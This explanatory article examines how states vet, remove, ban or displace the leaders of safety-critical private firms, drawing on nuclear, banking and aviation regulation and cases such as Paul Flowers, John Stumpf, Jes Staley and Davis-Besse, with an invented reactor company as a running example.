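# State intervention in the leadership and control of safety-critical private firms

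## What it means for a state to intervene in a firm's leadership

A state intervenes in a firm's leadership when a public authority vets, removes or replaces the people who run a private firm, or takes over a particular decision from them. Governments usually regulate what a company does and let it choose its own leaders. Banking supervisors, nuclear regulators and defence ministries in various countries have powers to intervene, mostly because a badly run firm in those industries can harm many people outside it. A newer dispute is whether similar powers should apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

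### How control of a company is normally divided

Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, whose *General Corporation Law* sets out the standard model. A board of directors manages the company's business or directs the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can dismiss any of them, with or without cause. If the directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need a cause unless the company's charter drops that requirement. The directors normally choose the chief executive and the other officers, who run daily operations. The state's guide to the law lists hiring and firing executives among the board's business decisions, along with long-term strategy. According to the law textbook Open Casebook, every American state has an equivalent rule giving the board authority to manage the business, and shareholders have no right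 to manage it directly.

A charter can change this arrangement substantially. It may give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, or give some directors more votes than others. A founder with a small stake can use these provisions to keep control of a board, and a government could use them too.

Regulators are outside a firm's chain of authority. They set rules for conduct and penalise firms that break them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, issues most of its licences to organisations and holds them answerable for their staff. In a 1990 notice, the agency said it had "preferred not to be involved in licensees' employment decisions" (attached to Evans (2002), *Re: Background Information*, an internal NRC email).

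The power to dismiss a chief executive belongs to the directors, who owe their duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders. Families who live downwind of a company's plant have no vote in electing those directors.

### Safety-critical firms and leadership failures

A safety-critical firm is one whose failures can cause serious harm to many people outside it. Examples include reactor operators, aircraft makers, large chemical works and, if financial ruin counts as harm, big banks. An accident would also ruin the firm's shareholders, so their interests largely overlap with the public's. But shareholders can lose only what they invested, and the harm to others can exceed that, so directors who serve their shareholders faithfully may still accept a risk that the public would refuse.

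A leadership failure is a safety problem that investigators can trace to the decisions, priorities or neglect of directors or senior executives rather than to a single technical fault. For example, a pipe might burst because of a flaw in the steel. The failure is technical if no inspection could have found the flaw, but it lies with the leadership if head office cancelled the inspection that would have found it. Most accidents probably involve both kinds of failure, and it takes an investigation to separate them.

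Regulators find the technical side of safety easier to police than management. An older GAO review, *Preventing Problem Plants Requires More Effective NRC Action*, found that the NRC relied heavily on plant operators' assurances about what they intended to change and had no process for ensuring that operators used competent managers.

### Six interventions in one invented case

Suppose a company called Eastmere Power owns one reactor, and its licence requires an inspection of the cooling pipes by 1 March. The company is short of cash and can't sell electricity during the five-week inspection, so the chief executive orders her staff to postpone it until September. The head of maintenance objects in writing. The directors see the memo and let the order stand, and so far nothing has leaked.

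A state with a power of approval could have acted before the chief executive took the job. The regulator applies a fitness test, which checks a person's honesty, competence and record, and the firm cannot appoint anyone who fails it. At Eastmere, this might have kept out a candidate who had postponed inspections elsewhere, but it would not have stopped an executive with a clean record who first faced a cash crisis in office.

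The U.S. Code's section on *Operators' licenses* directs the NRC to license the people who operate reactors, and in 1980 Congress told the agency to study licensing plant managers and senior company officers as well. NRC (1982), a letter to congressional leaders, explains that the staff advised against it mainly because technical responsibilities normally shrink as managerial ones grow. None of the federal agencies the staff contacted licensed anyone for managerial ability. One commissioner, Gilinsky, wanted the NRC at least to require a licence for the supervisor of operations, who did not then need one. He thought the plant manager should hold one too, since the manager has more responsibility than anyone else on the staff. The letter also explains that an operator at the controls may take direction only from someone with a senior operator's licence. Eastmere's chief executive therefore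 could not give orders to the person at the panel, although moving an inspection to September requires no licence.

Removal is a legal order that takes a named person out of a post. Bank supervisors have a well-known version of this power. If Eastmere's chief executive is removed, the directors who read the memo and did nothing appoint her successor, who inherits the same debts and the same September date. A prohibition goes further and bars her from the industry for a period or for life. The NRC said in 1990 that it wanted this power because someone dismissed from one plant for misconduct could look for work at another, often without the new employer knowing what had happened.

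The regulator could also withhold something the firm needs, without appointing anyone itself. It could suspend Eastmere's licence, or refuse to let the reactor restart, until the company has leaders the regulator trusts. The board would still do the hiring, but under pressure from lost sales. Under the U.S. Code's title on *The Public Health and Welfare*, the NRC may revoke a licence for a breach of its terms or for any condition that would have justified refusing the original application. Those grounds are plausibly broad enough to include bad management, although the statute does not mention it. However, customers lose the reactor's electricity while the board decides, and the board may prefer to keep its chief executive and argue with the regulator.

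An override replaces the decision and leaves everyone in post. The state orders Eastmere to inspect the pipes this month. No other intervention gets to the pipes so directly. It also leaves in place a chief executive who will make the next hundred decisions, most of which no regulator will hear about. (Because Eastmere's licence fixes the date, such an order is close to plain enforcement. It would be an override in the full sense if the licence had left the timing to the company and the state put its own judgment in place of the company's.)

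Displacement transfers management's powers to a person or body that the state or a court chooses. In finance, the familiar forms are conservatorship, which aims to restore a firm, and receivership, which aims to sell it or wind it up. American nuclear law has its own form. After revoking a licence, the NRC may order that possession of the reactor be taken from the company and that the plant keep running, if it finds that "public convenience and necessity" require it. In cases of extreme importance to national security or to public health and safety, it may enter and operate the plant before following the usual administrative procedures. Under either power, the government must pay just compensation for using the facility. Eastmere's shareholders would keep their shares, and the chief executive might keep her title, but neither would have any say over the reactor. The same licensed operators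 would presumably keep running it, since few other people know the plant.

A government that buys all of Eastmere gains the shareholders' powers. It can dismiss the directors at once without alleging any fault, and the new directors can dismiss the chief executive. The firm must still inspect its pipes, and it still needs money, now perhaps from taxpayers. The government also owns a firm that its own regulator polices. A small stake gives the government only the votes of any small shareholder, unless it holds a golden share, a special share with vetoes or board rights out of proportion to its size.

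These six forms of intervention cannot be consistently ranked from mild to severe. A long closure may harm Eastmere more than losing its chief executive, and shareholders may welcome a purchase at a generous price. It is more useful to distinguish changing the people from changing the decision. Approval, removal and conditions on leadership make the pipes safer only if other people would choose differently under the same financial pressure. An override does not depend on this, but it requires the regulator to know which decision was wrong.

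### Legal power and informal pressure

A legal power comes with written rules on who may use it and when, and with procedures for using it. For example, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) moves to revoke a licence, it must grant a hearing to anyone who requests one and whose interest the proceeding may affect.

Informal pressure is a government's use of threats, favours or public statements to obtain a change that it has no legal power to order. For example, the energy minister may have no power to remove Eastmere's chief executive, but he can telephone the chair of the board, say that he has lost confidence in the chief executive, and mention that the company's loan guarantee comes up for renewal in the spring. If the directors then vote her out, they have formally used only their ordinary power to dismiss an officer.

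Outsiders can seldom tell how much such a call influenced a board. When Nvidia's board reinstated its chief executive in November 2026, days after declining to, President Trump remarked that it "decided to do what we wanted them to do", according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*, while Nvidia described a unanimous vote by directors who had satisfied themselves that he was candid and capable. Both accounts can be true. *The President Has No Business Picking Nvidia's CEO*, a critical commentary from the Cato Institute, explains that a director who disagrees has to weigh how defiance might harm the company. A board may also hesitate to act later against an executive whom the head of government has publicly backed.

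Some conversations of this kind are proper. A board may need information that only officials have, and a frank word from a regulator can make a formal order unnecessary. American courts have distinguished persuasion from coercion, but in cases about speech. The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024), a briefing on the Supreme Court's decision in *NRA v. Vullo*, explains that officials may try to convince private parties but may not coerce them in order to punish or suppress disfavoured speech. Justice Sotomayor's opinion rests on the principle that officials may not do indirectly what the law bars them from doing directly, which Middle Tennessee State University's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* traces to a 1963 case about book distributors. Choosing a chief executive is not obviously speech, so it is unclear how much that ruling would help Eastmere's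 directors.

### Punishing a person and protecting the public

Whether to punish a reactor operator's chief executive depends on what she did and what she deserves for it. Replacing her can protect people living nearby even if she is blameless, as long as the reactor will be safer with someone else in charge. A fine punishes her, but protects those people only to the extent that it deters the next executive. Closing the reactor protects them immediately, but costs the shareholders more than it costs her.

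In practice the two purposes mix, as in the NRC's orders against individuals. The agency usually justifies these orders as protective. NRC records show that it barred one man to gain reasonable assurance that his involvement in licensed work would not compromise public health and safety. The 1990 proposal that Evans circulated separated the purposes in one respect. It allowed a fine only for misconduct that had put the licensee in violation of a rule, but it allowed an order for wilful misconduct that broke no rule if the NRC was left doubting that the public had adequate protection.

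The same proposal listed factors for deciding when to issue an order, and they mix protection with punishment. How closely the person was supervised bears on future risk, but the wrongdoer's gain from the misconduct sounds more like a matter for sentencing. In 2024, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Individuals*, the agency took no further action over falsified calibration certificates after considering a criminal conviction that already protected the public through a two-year ban from licensed work.

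When a rule mixes blame with protection, a finding about blame can decide whether the state may protect anyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first proposed a rule that would cover wilful misconduct, including "careless disregard" of the rules. An NRC notice in the Federal Register explains that the rule adopted in August 1991 covers any employee of a licensee or of its contractors, but only for deliberate misconduct. According to Evans, this means that the person knew of a controlling requirement and acted against it. The agency does use the rule against managers. In December 2024, for example, the NRC (2024) announced a three-year ban on a former manager of a radiography firm.

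Under that test, the rule would cover Eastmere's chief executive if she had read the licence and postponed the inspection anyway. It probably would not cover her if she had never asked what the licence required, even though the pipes would be in the same condition. The NRC could still act against the company, but a power over individuals that requires proof of deliberate wrongdoing will miss some of the neglect that the definition of a leadership failure includes.

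### Four questions to ask of any such power

State interventions in a firm's leadership differ in who decides, what they must find before acting, who runs the firm next, and when the intervention ends. The decision-maker may be a regulator, a minister, a court or a head of government, and these differ in expertise and in independence from politics. A statute can require proof of misconduct, a danger to the public, or merely an official's judgment that the public interest requires action.

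Three of the ways in which a government could act on Eastmere give very different answers:

| | Who decides | On what finding | Who runs the firm next | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC order barring the chief executive | The NRC | Deliberate misconduct | Whoever the board appoints | Usually on a date in the order, or earlier if the NRC relaxes it for good cause |
| NRC possession of the reactor after revoking the licence | The NRC, after consulting the state or federal agency with jurisdiction | Public convenience and necessity require the plant to keep running | The company keeps its board, but the plant runs under the NRC's order | When a new operating licence takes effect, or when the NRC judges the need to be over |
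| The minister's telephone call | The minister | None | Whoever the directors think will satisfy him | No fixed point |

The third question, who will run the firm afterwards, is the easiest to neglect when a legislature drafts a power, because the scandal that prompts the law is usually about the person who has to go. At Eastmere, the order barring the chief executive leaves the directors who let the inspection slip to choose her successor. The NRC can avoid that by taking possession of the plant, but it then needs someone able to run a reactor from the day it takes over.

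## Approving senior leaders before they take office

A British bank needs a regulator's approval before a new chief executive can take office. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. Together they run the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which started in 2016. Other countries have borrowed parts of the regime, but none has copied it in full, according to Mondaq's *The King's Speech*, a legal commentary.

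The regime grew out of the 2008 financial crisis. As the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) recounts, a parliamentary commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame for failures by "claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decision-making". The commission also thought regulators vetted too many people under the previous system, the Approved Persons Regime, and so paid too little attention to the few who made the important decisions.

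### How the British regime works

Suppose a bank wants to hire a chief finance officer. The post is on the regulators' list of senior management functions, along with the chief executive, the head of operations, the chair of the board and the chairs of its main committees. Before applying for approval, the bank must satisfy itself that the candidate is "fit and proper", which covers her qualifications, competence and personal character. It must also request references from all her relevant employers of the past six years, a rule meant to stop people from hiding a poor conduct record by changing firms. Foreign employers may disclose less because local law can restrict them.

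The bank then writes a statement of responsibilities, which sets out what she will answer for. A chief finance officer always answers for the firm's financial resources and reports on them directly to the board. The regulators list further responsibilities, such as whistleblowing and outsourcing, and the bank must assign each to one of its senior managers. If something goes wrong, the documents should show which manager was responsible for it.

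The regulators review the written application and sometimes interview the candidate. They have three months to decide, and the FCA reports that the PRA recently decided 98% of cases within two months. They can refuse the candidate or approve her, with or without a time limit or conditions.

Once in office, a bank's finance chief must take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under control and within the rules. If the bank breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can act against her personally, but it must show that she failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. Unlike the NRC's rule on deliberate misconduct, this duty can apply to a finance chief who never asked an obvious question.

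Every year, the bank must reassess its senior managers and certify that more junior staff whose work could cause significant harm are fit for their roles. The regulators don't approve these junior staff.

### What the PRA measured

For its 2020 evaluation, the PRA examined whether the regime had made individuals take more responsibility and made it easier to hold them to account. It surveyed a sample of 140 firms and their senior managers, polled its own supervisors, interviewed practitioners and reviewed regulatory data. Among those who replied, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said behaviour in the industry had improved. About 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account.

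These are opinions, and the PRA collected most of them from firms it regulates. It urged some caution for that reason. The survey covered less than 10% of the institutions concerned, which Reid criticises in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, but a balanced sample of that size can be informative. The bigger problem is that a bank has little to gain from telling its supervisor that the rules don't work. The evaluation also cites an independent survey of bank employees, in which the share who agreed that their senior leaders take responsibility when things go wrong rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. That is encouraging, but there was no comparison group, so other changes in banking could account for it. None of these figures show whether banks became less likely to fail.

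In the year to September 2020, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) received 1,360 applications and approved 1,146, including some from the year before. Firms withdrew 98. The regulators interviewed only about 5% of candidates, and the PRA had never formally rejected anyone. Approval may be close to automatic, or firms may withdraw weak candidates once they sense doubt, or never put them forward. The PRA considers its screening effective, but it does not give the reasons for the withdrawals, which would be the best evidence either way.

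Enforcement has been rare. Over about four and a half years, firms notified the PRA only 16 times of disciplinary action against senior managers for breaking conduct rules, although there were some 7,850 senior management functions. Mondaq reported in 2026 that regulators had still brought no case under the duty to take reasonable steps. Much of the regime's effect on behaviour therefore depends on managers believing that regulators will enforce it.

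### Britain cuts back the list

In July 2025, the government opened a consultation on loosening the regime. The government and the regulators both aim to halve the regulatory burden. A first set of changes, mostly procedural, began to take effect on 24 April 2026. The larger changes need new legislation, and the regulators proposed rules to accompany it on 22 October 2026.

National Law Review's *SM&CR Phase 2* (2026) says these proposals would end the certification of junior staff. For some senior posts, firms would do their own checks and notify the regulator instead of seeking approval. These posts include the head of internal audit, the senior independent director and the chairs of the risk, audit and remuneration committees. The chief executive, the finance and risk chiefs and the chair of the board would still need approval. So would the head of operations, because of the risks from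 AI and cyber incidents, but the regulators intend to review this after two years. Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026) says the PRA would receive around 43% fewer applications for approval, and that the regulators aim to publish final rules by 30 June 2027. In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House of Commons, according to UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

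Most respondents to the government's consultation welcomed fewer approvals, but a minority warned that firms might appoint unsuitable people under pressure from group headquarters, according to HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* raise a similar worry. The risk is more serious because the posts affected include heads of internal audit and chairs of audit committees, whose job is to check the executives. Under the proposals, one of the firm's own senior managers would be responsible for vetting them. However, they would keep the same legal duties, and regulators could still insist on approval where they had serious concerns about how a firm was governed. With fewer files to read, regulators could also choose to interview more of the remaining candidates.

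Ireland's central bank also plans a 60% cut in the number of finance roles that need vetting in advance. An external review found that its list was significantly longer than those of other countries (The Irish Times, *Central Bank plans 60% cut in finance roles requiring pre-vetting*, 2026).

### Bank supervisors in the euro area and the United States

The European Central Bank, which directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, assesses their board members, including non-executives. It considers each director's experience, reputation, conflicts of interest, independence of mind and time available for the job. It also checks whether the board as a whole has enough knowledge, so one director's expertise can make up for a gap in another's. National law governs much of the procedure, and in some countries supervisors have traditionally assessed directors after they took their seats.

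American law is narrower and normally lets a healthy, established bank hire whom it likes. Under section 1831i of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a bank that is short of capital or otherwise in a "troubled condition" must give its federal regulator advance notice, normally 30 days, of a new director or senior executive. The regulator can also require notice in other cases where it thinks this appropriate. It must block anyone whose competence, experience, character or integrity would make their appointment contrary to the interests of depositors or the public.

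Vetting new executives only when a bank is in trouble saves a great deal of paperwork, and the regulator can ask whether a candidate is suited to a problem it already knows about. But the executives who got the bank into trouble may have taken office when it was healthy, in which case no regulator vetted them under this rule.

### Posts in aviation, nuclear power and defence

US aviation rules concentrate on technical managers. Section 119.65 of the federal aviation regulations requires a large airline to have a director of safety, a director of operations, a chief pilot, a director of maintenance and a chief inspector, or an equivalent arrangement that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts. Section 119.67 sets qualifications for most of these posts. A director of operations, for example, needs an airline transport pilot certificate and recent managerial experience. The list does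 not include the chief executive. Similarly, the head of a nuclear company does not need a reactor operator's licence.

Part 5 of the same regulations also requires an airline to name an accountable executive, who has final authority over its operations, controls the money and staff they need, and is ultimately responsible for their safety. In 2024 the FAA extended this requirement to smaller operators and some manufacturers, including Boeing. European rules likewise require an airline to appoint an accountable manager with the authority to ensure that it can pay for its activities and carry them out in line with the regulations.

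The American rule on accountable executives stops a company from giving responsibility for safety to someone without a budget, but it does not test the person's judgement or experience. At Eastmere, the head of maintenance could object to the postponement but could not pay for the shutdown. Under a rule like Part 5, responsibility would rest with whoever could pay for it, presumably the chief executive.

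British nuclear licences focus on the organisation more than the individual. Licence condition 36 requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which enforces the licences, can order the operator to halt such a change. If Eastmere were a British company and its chief executive wanted to cut the maintenance department by half, she would first have to assess the effect on safety. A condition like this can catch a dangerous decision by a leader with a spotless record, but it does not cover decisions that leave the organisation unchanged, such as postponing one inspection.

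The United States intervenes more deeply in the boards of foreign-owned defence contractors, though to protect national security rather than safety. Under a proxy agreement, the foreign parent hands its voting rights to government-approved American citizens with security clearances and keeps a say over only a few major matters, such as a sale or merger of the company. A special security agreement is less restrictive. It lets the parent keep seats on the board, but government-approved outside directors must outnumber its representatives. These directors keep secrets from the owner and prevent it from influencing classified work. A proxy holder can meet all the requirements without knowing much about how to build a safe aircraft. The government can impose these terms because a company that refuses them may lose its access to classified contracts.

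### Paul Flowers at the Co-operative Bank

The best-known failure of British vetting happened under the old Approved Persons Regime. Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister with no senior banking experience, became chair of the Co-operative Bank in 2010 with the approval of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the predecessor of the PRA and FCA. Moore (2014) reports in *Co-op Bank boss Paul Flowers was right choice at the time* that a panel of three approved him after a 90-minute interview. The FSA asked for no references and did not check whether the Co-op group had taken any up, according to The Irish Times' *London Briefing*.

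In 2013 the bank needed rescuing because it was £1.5 billion short of capital, and Flowers stepped down that June. In November he told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that the bank had about £3 billion of assets, when it actually had about £47 billion.

Clive Adamson, who had led the panel, told the same committee that he stood by the decision. The committee's chair, Andrew Tyrie, called the decision negligent, as Investment Week reported. In a later report, the committee described the Approved Persons Regime as a "narrow box-ticking exercise", according to COVER's *Approved Person Regime inadequate says report*.

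The panel almost certainly knew that Flowers lacked banking experience, so it presumably decided that a chair did not need it. That view had some basis. A chair's main job is to run the board, and according to The Herald, Andrew Bailey, then head of the PRA, told MPs that Flowers's fellow directors thought him effective, although Bailey himself found him pompous and saw no financial background. Other directors could supply the financial knowledge, including a deputy chair who had previously chaired the Britannia Building Society.

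Sir Christopher Kelly's independent review of the Co-operative Bank, published in 2014, traced much of the bank's capital shortfall to commercial property loans that came with Britannia. The bank had taken over Britannia in 2009, before Paul Flowers became chair. A better-qualified chair might have found the losses sooner, but rejecting Flowers in 2010 would not have undone the merger.

Today the bank would have to obtain references for Flowers, although it's hard to know what they would have revealed. The regulators might not interview him, since they were interviewing few candidates in 2020. The FCA banned him from the industry in 2018 because he had used a work phone to call a premium-rate chat line and a work email account to send sexually explicit messages and discuss illegal drugs. None of those grounds concerned the bank's losses. Regulators found it easier to prove personal misconduct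 than to prove that someone had been a poor chair.

### Can vetting detect poor safety judgement?

Poor judgement about safety often does not appear in the record that a fitness test examines, because most dangerous decisions do not lead to an accident. Suppose that each time an executive postpones an inspection, there is a 2% chance of a serious leak. An executive who postpones ten inspections would have about an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of reaching the next job interview without a leak on record, and a history of keeping costs down might make that executive more attractive to a board. A careful executive can also have an accident on her record through bad luck.

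A reference from a previous employer helps only if that employer saw the decision as a mistake. If Eastmere's chief executive applied to run another reactor, her reference would come from the company whose directors read the warning memo and let her order stand.

A regulator could assess judgement more directly by asking a candidate about the last time a subordinate objected on safety grounds, and then telephoning the subordinate. This would take far more staff time than reviewing documents, and a well-prepared candidate could still choose a flattering example. But it would test how the candidate responds to bad news, which reviewing qualifications does not. Such vetting is more feasible for a few dozen chief executives than for the thousands of people British financial regulators have been approving.

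A regulator could also assess a candidate's judgement by approving her for a limited time, such as a year, and then examining the decisions she had made, including those that had not yet caused any harm. British regulators already have this power, but the PRA found that they had used it much less than expected. HM Treasury now plans to let them approve candidates with time limits or conditions without the statutory notices that such approvals currently require.

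## Removing and banning individual executives

Vetting takes place before a candidate has made any decisions in the job. Under section 1818(e) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, American bank regulators can order an executive's removal for what she has done in office and bar her from the industry for life. The law is a good model because it covers the whole process, from the grounds for acting to the appeal.

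Congress created the power to remove bankers in 1933, hoping it would make them take supervisors' informal advice more seriously. According to *The Banker Removal Power* (Lin and Menand, 2022), Congress limited the power to cases of dishonesty in 1966 but lifted that limit in 1978 because it was worried about growing misconduct among executives. It expanded the power again in 1989, after hundreds of costly bank failures. Three agencies now hold it for the banks they supervise: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits.

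### Three findings and a hearing

To remove or bar a banker, a regulator must establish misconduct, effect and culpability. Misconduct usually means that the banker broke the law, engaged in an "unsafe or unsound" practice or breached a fiduciary duty.

The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions*, a chapter of its enforcement manual, lists three ways to show the effect of a banker's misconduct: the bank has suffered, or probably will suffer, financial loss or other damage; the misconduct has harmed, or could harm, depositors' interests; or the banker gained from it. Culpability means either personal dishonesty or a wilful or continuing disregard for the bank's safety or soundness.

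The power to remove executives depends heavily on how regulators interpret "unsafe or unsound". In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed to define the phrase mainly by actual or likely material harm to a bank's finances. Sufranski, commenting in a personal capacity, called the proposal contrary to law and said it would limit the agencies' ability to act. Under such a definition, regulators might struggle to act against a gamble with a small chance of a very large loss.

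The U.S. Code's *Termination of status as insured depository institution* also sets out the procedure. The agency serves the banker a written notice that states the alleged facts and sets a hearing, normally 30 to 60 days later. An administrative law judge, who belongs to the executive branch rather than the courts, hears the evidence and recommends a decision. The agency then makes the final decision, and the banker has 30 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

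If the agency thinks the bank or its depositors need immediate protection, it can suspend the banker before the hearing. The banker then has ten days to ask a district court to lift the suspension. The agency can still bring a case up to six years after a banker resigns.

### John Stumpf and a luckier executive

John Stumpf was chair and chief executive of Wells Fargo while its employees, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts without customers' authorisation. He resigned in October 2016. On 23 January 2020 the OCC (2020) announced that he had agreed to a ban from the banking industry and a $17.5 million penalty. According to BankersOnline's *Former Wells Fargo CEO banned and fined $17.5M* (2020), he had already forfeited unvested shares worth about $41 million, along with his salary and bonus for 2016, and the bank had recovered about $28 million in incentive pay.

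Because Stumpf settled, no judge ruled on the case against him, but each finding had some basis. Opening accounts without permission breaks the law, and a chief executive who lets it continue is arguably running the bank in an unsafe or unsound way. The scandal cost the bank a great deal of money, which would establish effect. Culpability would probably have been the main dispute. Stumpf did not open the accounts himself, so the OCC would have had to show that he knew enough about the problem for his inaction to count as wilful or continuing disregard.

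The OCC charged five other former executives on the same day. One of them, Carrie Tolstedt, had run the division where the misconduct took place. Her case lasted until March 2023, when the OCC (2023) announced a settlement that included a ban and a $17 million penalty.

Suppose that Congress applied the same three findings to nuclear companies, and the regulator wanted to remove Eastmere's chief executive for postponing the pipe inspection. Missing the date in the licence is misconduct. If she read the written objection from her head of maintenance, the regulator also has good evidence that she wilfully disregarded safety.

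Effect is the hardest finding to make. The pipes have not leaked, and the company has kept selling electricity. If the chance of a serious leak is 2%, the company probably will not suffer any damage. The regulator could look for a personal gain to the executive, such as a bonus tied to output, but whether she has one is unrelated to how dangerous the delay is.

The bank law protects depositors better because it requires only that the misconduct *could* harm their interests. A legislature adapting the law to a dangerous industry would need to give the same protection to the people at risk, such as those living near a reactor. Otherwise the regulator might have to wait for an accident before it could remove an executive whose misconduct could cause one.

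### The Federal Reserve's record

The Federal Reserve seldom uses its power to remove or ban bankers. Lin and Menand collected its orders from 1989 to 2019 and found an average of 7.2 a year. They also found that 91% of the orders barred people who no longer worked at a bank. For example, it banned a teller whom SunTrust Bank had already fired for stealing $21,200.

The Federal Reserve used to act mostly against senior bankers. Between 1989 and 1993, over 75% of its orders in domestic cases were against presidents, chief executives, board chairs and directors. In the five years to 2019, 72% barred low- and mid-level employees who had already lost their jobs. Lin and Menand report that over roughly two decades, the largest American banks paid $195 billion in fines and penalties, but the Federal Reserve removed none of their senior executives.

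Of the 190 orders examined, only three dealt with poor oversight or reckless management, and two of those were against people who had jointly supervised the same rogue trader. The other 187 were against people who had themselves taken part in unlawful activities. The shift towards junior staff came as banks merged and grew, and the two are probably connected. The president of a small bank may approve a bad loan personally, but at a large bank many layers of management separate the chief executive from the transaction, which makes it much harder to prove what he knew.

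Lin and Menand want regulators to use the power against senior executives again. They argue that shareholders have strong incentives to encourage risky investments because the government backs the banks, and that written rules can never cover every unsafe practice. The risk of losing their careers gives executives a reason to be careful even when shareholders encourage risk and no rule forbids it.

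A threat can change behaviour even if the regulator never carries it out, so a low number of orders doesn't prove that the power is useless. But the leaders of major banks are unlikely to have worried much about a power that the Federal Reserve had not used against any of them for twenty years. The figures do not cover the OCC, which banned Stumpf, or the FDIC, and in 2022 little was known about how either agency used its power.

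### Jes Staley's letter to the regulator

British law has a simpler test. Under section 56 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA can ban anyone it considers not to be a "fit and proper person". It does not have to show that the person caused a loss or gained anything. Fitness includes competence, so in principle the FCA could ban an honest but dangerously incompetent executive.

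Its most prominent case was about honesty with the regulator. In August 2019, after press reports linked Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the FCA asked the bank for assurance that it had looked into the matter. Barclays replied in a letter that the two men did not have a close relationship and that their last contact was well before Staley joined the bank in 2015. Staley did not write the letter, but he saw a near-final draft and confirmed he was comfortable with it.

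JPMorgan, Staley's former employer, then found emails between him and Epstein. In them Staley called Epstein one of his "deepest" and "most cherished" friends, according to the FCA (2025), and the two were in contact in the days before Barclays announced Staley's appointment. The FCA charged him with recklessly approving a misleading letter and with failing to be open with his regulator. In May 2023 it decided to ban him and fine him about £1.8 million.

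Staley took the case to the Upper Tribunal, which is independent of the FCA. He argued that the letter was only meant to answer whether he or Barclays had known of Epstein's crimes or taken part in them. The tribunal rejected this in *James Edward Staley v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2025), finding that he knew both statements were inaccurate and that the FCA would rely on them. This was reckless because he unreasonably took a risk he knew about, and such recklessness shows a lack of integrity even without a finding of dishonesty.

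The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), dated 23 July, bars Staley from senior management and other influential roles in regulated financial firms and fines him £1,107,306.92. The tribunal had reduced the fine because Barclays had since cancelled deferred shares that the FCA had counted as income. The tribunal set the fine itself, but on the ban it considered only whether the FCA's decision was reasonable. It described bans as protective measures that are not primarily meant to punish.

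By then almost six years had passed since the letter, and Staley had left Barclays in 2021. The tribunal accepted that he appeared to have run the bank very well. His lack of candour still matters for safety, because a regulator has to trust much of what executives tell it, which at a reactor could include the condition of the pipes.

An earlier case makes it even less clear which failings lead to a ban. In 2018 the FCA and the PRA fined Staley £642,430 over his response to an anonymous letter from a whistleblower, but left him in post. They treated this as a failure of skill, care and diligence rather than of integrity. In a safety-critical firm, though, the most important thing about a chief executive may be how they respond to warnings from subordinates.

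Staley was the first current or former chief executive of a "Big Four" British bank whom the FCA had tried to ban, according to 4 Stone Buildings' *Staley v FCA* (2025), a note from barristers' chambers that acted for the FCA. The FCA does not always win such cases. One Essex Court's *Thomas Seiler, Louise Whitestone and Gustavo Raitzin v. Financial Conduct Authority* (2023) reports that the tribunal sided with three people whom the FCA had accused of lacking integrity and wanted to ban over commissions that the private bank Julius Baer had paid for introductions to companies.

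### The Davis-Besse orders

The NRC's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Deliberate misconduct*, covers deliberate conduct that would have put the company in violation if nobody had detected it, and the agency does not have to show that any harm followed. The rule also covers anyone who deliberately submits information that they know to be materially incomplete or inaccurate. Avoiding harm from the pipes would therefore not protect Eastmere's chief executive, but the NRC would have to prove what she knew.

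Her postponed inspection closely resembles one at Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio. In 2001 the NRC told operators of that type of reactor to check by 31 December for leaks around the tubes that pass through the reactor vessel's lid. FirstEnergy, which ran the plant, asked for three more months. Senior NRC officials overrode staff who wanted an immediate shutdown and let the reactor run until 16 February 2002, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006). The inspection then revealed that leaks had badly corroded the lid.

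The NRC (2006) said it would have shut the plant at once if it had known about the leakage. FirstEnergy had given it inaccurate and incomplete information about how thoroughly workers had cleaned and inspected the lid. The company paid the NRC a $5.45 million penalty and later agreed to pay $28 million to resolve the criminal case. The reactor was out of service for two years.

The NRC issued orders against five people, none of whom ran the plant or the company. It first sought to bar Andrew Siemaszko, a system engineer, for five years (NRC, 2005). In January 2006 it barred the manager of design engineering, the technical services director and a compliance supervisor for five years each, and a senior design engineer for one year. All had already left FirstEnergy.

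FirstEnergy's own analysis traced the neglect to a focus on production that its management had established. But the rule on deliberate misconduct applies most easily to people who prepare false statements, which the chief executive of a large company rarely does. At a small firm, the person who breaks the rule may also be in charge, as with the radiography manager whom the NRC banned in 2024.

Siemaszko, one of the engineers, said through his lawyer that he was innocent and had tried to clean the lid during a shutdown in 2000, according to ENR, a construction trade magazine. A federal jury later convicted him of making false statements.

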